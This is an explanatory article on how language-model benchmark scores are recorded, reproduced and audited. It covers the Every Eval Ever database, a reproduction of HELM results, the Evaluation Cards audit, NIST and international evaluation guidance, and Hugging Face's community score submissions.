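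The project supplies converters for HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, so that people don't have to retype their old results into a new format. Contributors have added converters for public leaderboards. A validator then checks each file for required fields and correct data types.

The format requires little, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include results whose settings nobody had published. A file must identify the model, the source and the evaluation software, but it can pass validation without a temperature, token limit or prompt. Contributors leave unknown settings blank instead of filling in a likely default.

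By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, and most of its settings were blank. Over 98% of the results had no known provider or platform. When the 31 source formats were weighted equally, an average of 27% of results included the platform and 23% included the temperature. The platform figures differed so much because 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers.

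The settings behind a score, when they are reported, can change how the score is interpreted. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.1 by 77.8% to 42.2% with the Claude Code scaffold. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 loses by 42.2% to 51.1%. A database that stored only the model, benchmark and score would contain four scores that seem to contradict each other.

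### Why the database keeps conflicting scores

Both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, are valid records in Every Eval Ever. Each has its own identifier and lists the harness that produced it. If someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the validator would give a warning, but the database would accept the record with that field marked as missing.

Batzner and colleagues give two reasons for not choosing between conflicting scores. First, no fixed list of settings identifies an evaluation completely, so software can't reliably decide that two records describe the same test. Second, when both methods are valid, neither score is wrong. Maintainers can mark a record as disputed, withdrawn or replaced, but they never edit or delete it, so earlier analyses that used it can still be checked.

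This seems right for an archive, but users are left with the hard work of checking which scores are comparable and which are duplicates. Someone who downloads all the MMLU scores and averages them will mix different tests and may count some runs twice.

### Three models rerun on HELM

Batzner and colleagues used the format to test how well HELM's published results could be reproduced. They ran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks, then converted the official results and their own to the common format. They matched the questions by a hash, a short code computed from the text of the prompt and its correct answer, and counted how often the two scores for a question were identical.

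Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 could be compared. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, where a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official and new runs each had 1,000 examples, numbered in the same way, but had no examples in common. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws from it with a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a common data-processing library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with the old and new versions of pandas. Matching the examples by number would have paired unrelated questions without any warning.

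The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a test of reasoning from stated facts and rules. Its official replies were all empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and some earned points. HELM is set to end a reply at the first line break, and every reply in the official run began with one, so the software left it empty. That run had probably gone through the provider Together AI, while the new one used Hugging Face's software locally. The common format made the empty replies easy to spot, but Batzner and colleagues had to search HELM's files and code to find the cause.

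On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. Here the cause was probably chance, because HELM samples these answers at a temperature of 1. If a model has a probability p of earning the point on a question, two independent runs agree with a probability of

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.04, the expected agreement p² + (1 − p)² is 0.0016 + 0.9216, or 92%. Agreement is higher when some questions are much easier than others. Two runs of a model with a 50% chance on every question would agree half of the time, but two runs of a model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong would agree every time.

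The WikiFact records also contained a discrepancy, because the settings specified five replies per question but the official files held only one. The comparison was therefore between one attempt and five. A record can state a setting correctly even when the software did something different, which is a good reason to keep the replies as well.

Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not separate the possible causes.

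### The Evaluation Cards audit

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines the Every Eval Ever data with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and uses the combined data to audit public reporting. The audit covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The accompanying website shows which settings are missing, who reported each score and whether other reports disagree.

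| Finding | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reports a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Parties' scores differ by more than the threshold | 7.2% | About 900 pairs with more than one party |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric |

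The basic settings are temperature and the token limit. For agents, Reuel and colleagues also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, but no agent result included the last two. For 180 pairs with reports from both the developer and a third party, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

A record that gives a temperature and a token limit meets this standard even if it omits the prompt, so fewer than 3.5% of the results are likely to be reproducible from their records alone.

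In another respect the audit may be too harsh, because a blank field can mean that the project didn't collect the setting. One of the paper's sample records, a HELM result for GPT-4o, lists the platform and HELM's version as "unknown" and contains no decoding settings, although HELM lets anyone inspect its prompts and replies. The project took the score from the leaderboard's summary file, which lacks those details. Some developers' settings may likewise be in a report that nobody has converted into a record.

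The same problem affects the finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of 28 desirable fields filled in. Much of this information comes from automatically generated descriptions, which the project had for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description have 93% of the fields filled in and the others 11%. The median benchmark's figure is therefore probably low because the project had no description of it, regardless of how good the benchmark's own documentation is.

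A smaller study suggests that much of the missing information was never published. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers on systems that call language models in several steps. They found no controls on randomness in 75% of the papers and no record of the intermediate steps in 61%.

The last two rows of the table don't contradict each other, because they have different denominators. About 900 pairs have scores from more than one party, and in 7.2% of them, or about 65, the scores differ by more than the threshold on at least one metric. The 51.9% is 94 of the 181 groups in which two or more organisations have scores on the same metric. A pair can contribute several such groups, but most of the 900 probably contribute none because the parties used different metrics or subsets, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. If so, many pairs counted as agreeing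 in the 7.2% figure had no scores that could be compared, and 51.9% is the better estimate of disagreement where comparison is possible, although it comes from a small and perhaps unusual part of the data.

The audit's threshold for divergence is 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, regardless of the number of questions. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, two single runs of one model on GPQA Diamond would differ by more than 5 points about a fifth of the time by chance, and the audit would flag those pairs as divergent. It would not flag the 4-point gap between OpenAI's and HELM's MMLU scores for GPT-4, even though that gap is too large to be chance.

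Some of the apparent disagreements may also come from comparing scores for different models or benchmarks. Sources spell model and benchmark names in many ways, and a manual check found that the software that matches them was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. In the paper's most striking example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes and the example doesn't specify one, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

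The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, has since grown to cover 134,652 combinations. It reports that 78% lack at least one setting and that 21% of comparable groups diverge between parties. The site seems to count a different list of settings from the paper, so its lower figures don't show that reporting has improved.

### Official guidance

The main official document in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The document is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST published it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network's July 2026 guidance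 builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft, so NIST had probably not finished the document by then.

The international guidance says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model to find out what it can do at its best. They should then record every change and its effect, and tune on different questions from those used for the reported scores. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test.

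This division is hard to apply to small benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond it would leave about 40 to 60 questions, and a score of 85% on them would have a standard error of around 5 points. The guidance treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning questions as more important. It does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

### Scores on Hugging Face's model pages

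Official guidance reaches evaluators, but many people who choose an open model look only at its Hugging Face page. Since February 2026, the company's Community Evals feature has let anyone propose a score for a model's page by submitting a small file. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that a badge shows whether the score came from the model's author, came from the community or was independently verified. The score also appears on the benchmark's leaderboard, and the benchmark's page includes instructions for running it with Inspect.

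The file's only required fields are the benchmark, the task and the score, which is no more than a release table usually gives. The date, notes on the method and a link to a full record are optional. The coalition's converter adds that link for results from Every Eval Ever, so a reader can click from the score to whatever settings the database has. The converter so far supports MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam.

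Before submitting scores, the converter checks for existing ones for the same model and task and flags any conflict for a person to review. Unlike Every Eval Ever, Hugging Face lets a model's author reject proposed scores or hide results on the model's page. An author could therefore keep an unflattering independent score off the page that most users see.

### Limits of disclosure

Even a complete record can't make scores from two different tests comparable. A reader who knows that one MMLU score came from HELM and the other from lm-evaluation-harness can avoid comparing them, but can't calculate what either model would have scored in the other program. A few kinds of score, such as perplexity, can be converted if the record includes the total loss and the number of words. For accuracy, somebody usually has to run the test again.

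Developers also have little reason to fill in the fields. Doing so takes time, helps competitors, and may reveal that a high score needed an expensive setting. Türkoğlu found that many developers copy rivals' scores from other reports, and their records of those scores can be no better than the reports they copied from. Reuel and colleagues make missing fields visible to readers but don't try to enforce a reporting standard, and blank fields do a company little harm if its rivals leave the same ones blank. Rules may have more effect. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be demonstrably reproducible, though it covers safety and security evaluations rather than release tables.

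Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, even though a badly designed test can be fully documented.

Publishing the file of questions and replies, the most useful part of a record, can damage the benchmark. The questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models, as happened with BIG-bench, or a model with internet access could look them up during a test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that avoids this by testing models on unpublished data. However, outsiders can't inspect unpublished questions for mistakes.

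As a compromise, evaluators could publish a hash of each question with the model's score on it. Two evaluators could then confirm that they had used the same questions and run a paired test without revealing the questions. The hash would have to cover the question alone, because a hash of the whole prompt, as in the HELM study, changes with the template. Every Eval Ever's format for individual questions would also need to change, since it currently requires the input. If evaluators also withheld the model's replies, outsiders could not discover a fault like Pythia's empty answers.
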